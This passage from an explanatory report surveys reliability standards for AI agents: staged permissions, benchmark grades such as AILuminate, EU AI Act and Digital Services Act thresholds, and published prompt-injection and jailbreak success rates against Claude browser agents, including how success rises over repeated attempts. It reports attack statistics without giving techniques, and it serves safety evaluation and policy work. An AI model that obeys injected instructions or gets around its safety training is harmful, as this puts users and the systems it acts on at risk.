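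A developer can also introduce permissions in stages. At first, the agent might only propose deletions for the user to carry out. The developer counts the bad proposals and lets the agent delete things itself only once bad proposals are rare enough. The first users then face mostly reversible failures, while the developer still collects evidence about dangerous tasks. This is considerably safer than giving every permission to the first 1,000 people, though it works less well for self-driving cars, which can't wait for approval before each turn.

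Anthropic took some precautions of this kind, blocking the extension from financial websites and looking for testers without safety-critical systems. Such precautions protect testers but limit what the developer can learn. A pilot that excludes banking reveals little about how an agent would handle a bank account, so the developer needs a new pilot when it lifts the restriction.

### What current standards and rules require

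Few current requirements or recommendations set a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated pilot to real work, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. An agent that writes code, for example, might face especially strict limits on destructive operations. Rabanser and colleagues let each organisation choose its own minimum scores. They warn that developers could train for good scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that a good score should not be treated as sufficient grounds for release.

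In March 2026, the same research group, Princeton CITP, wrote to the American standards agency NIST with an estimate that agents will probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable to work autonomously where failures could threaten critical infrastructure or public safety. No agent came close at the time. The group thought that a straight-line projection might put this level a few years away, but that the last fractions of a percent would be much harder to gain than the first. Even at 99.999%, the agent in the running example would fail 500 times a day. That might be acceptable if nearly all the failures were minor, but the estimate doesn't distinguish minor failures from severe ones.

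MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI, has a numerical standard for chat systems. Its AILuminate benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard and uses 12,000 secret prompts per language for the official test. A system earns the top grade, Excellent, if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules, which means fewer than 12 answers in 12,000. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference:

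| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share |

The reference comes from small open models, so an unchanged system's grade can get worse when those models improve. This encourages progress, but a buyer can't tell from a grade of Good how often the system fails.

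No system had earned the top grade, Excellent, when MLCommons published its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a related test of how systems respond to deliberate attempts to get around their safety training. This may be partly because MLCommons designed the automatic grader to miss as few bad answers as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 500, even a perfect system would have 0.2% of its answers marked bad and miss the top grade.

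The benchmark uses only hazardous prompts, so its 0.1% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. If one in 10,000 of the running agent's tasks resembled these prompts, an Excellent agent would give about five bad answers a day. The benchmark also tests only single answers to single prompts, not a series of actions. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a reliability standard for agents as work in progress.

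Companies tend to report what a test measured without naming a rate that would have stopped the release. Before piloting its browser extension, Anthropic said it wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero", which doesn't specify a target. When it expanded the extension in November 2025, it wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". A later help page put the rate below 0.08% with Claude Opus 4.8 and its safeguards, but Anthropic still described the chance of an attack as "non-zero" and advised caution. At the general release, it called prompt injection "a moving target".

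Claude Opus 4.5 let through 1.4% of attacks in the November test and 16.7% in the harder 2026 test, where it had the best safeguards from November. Some settings may also have differed, but a twelvefold increase suggests that the first figure depended as much on the attacks as on the agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a very good result, but by the rule of three, it would be consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3% even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks.

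A robustness target for deliberate attacks has to state how many attempts the attacker gets, because repeated attacks are more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. By the 200th, 78.6% had succeeded without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, 79% of attacks would have succeeded within eight attempts. The slower rise suggests that some attacks had almost no chance of succeeding, however often the testers repeated them.

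Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives, but it sets no maximum failure rate. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people. Developers can meet the robustness requirement partly through backups and fail-safe plans, and they must state a system's accuracy in its instructions. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit, so an agent that screens applicants for ten companies has the same duty as one that screens them for 10,000.

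These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as machinery.

The number of users also matters in the part of the Act that covers general-purpose models posing a systemic risk. Most models fall into this group because of the computing used to train them, but the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Developers of designated models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties, which have applied since August 2025, don't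 include a maximum failure rate either.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a simpler threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. An online platform or search engine that reaches it must assess its systemic risks every year, take measures against them and pay for an independent audit. It must also assess the risks before it introduces features likely to have a critical effect on them. The Act wouldn't cover an agent that only works privately for each user, because it is neither a platform nor a search engine. The threshold also has the same weakness as a separate cap for each firm, since two services with 30 million users each stay below it while together reaching more people than one service with 45 million.

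| Source | Does it contain a number? | Does it depend on the number of users? |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues' advice | No | No, on autonomy |
| Princeton CITP's letter | 99.9% to 99.999% reliability | No, on autonomy and the stakes |
| AILuminate's top grade | Less than 0.1% of answers break the rules | No |
| Anthropic's statements | Measured attack success rates, but no limit | No |
| AI Act, robustness duty | No | No, mainly on purpose |
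| AI Act, reach criteria | 10,000 business users | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | Yes |

None of them sets a maximum failure rate that falls as use grows. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires a platform that grows from 44 million to 46 million monthly users in the EU to start assessing its systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how often the platform may fail at either size.
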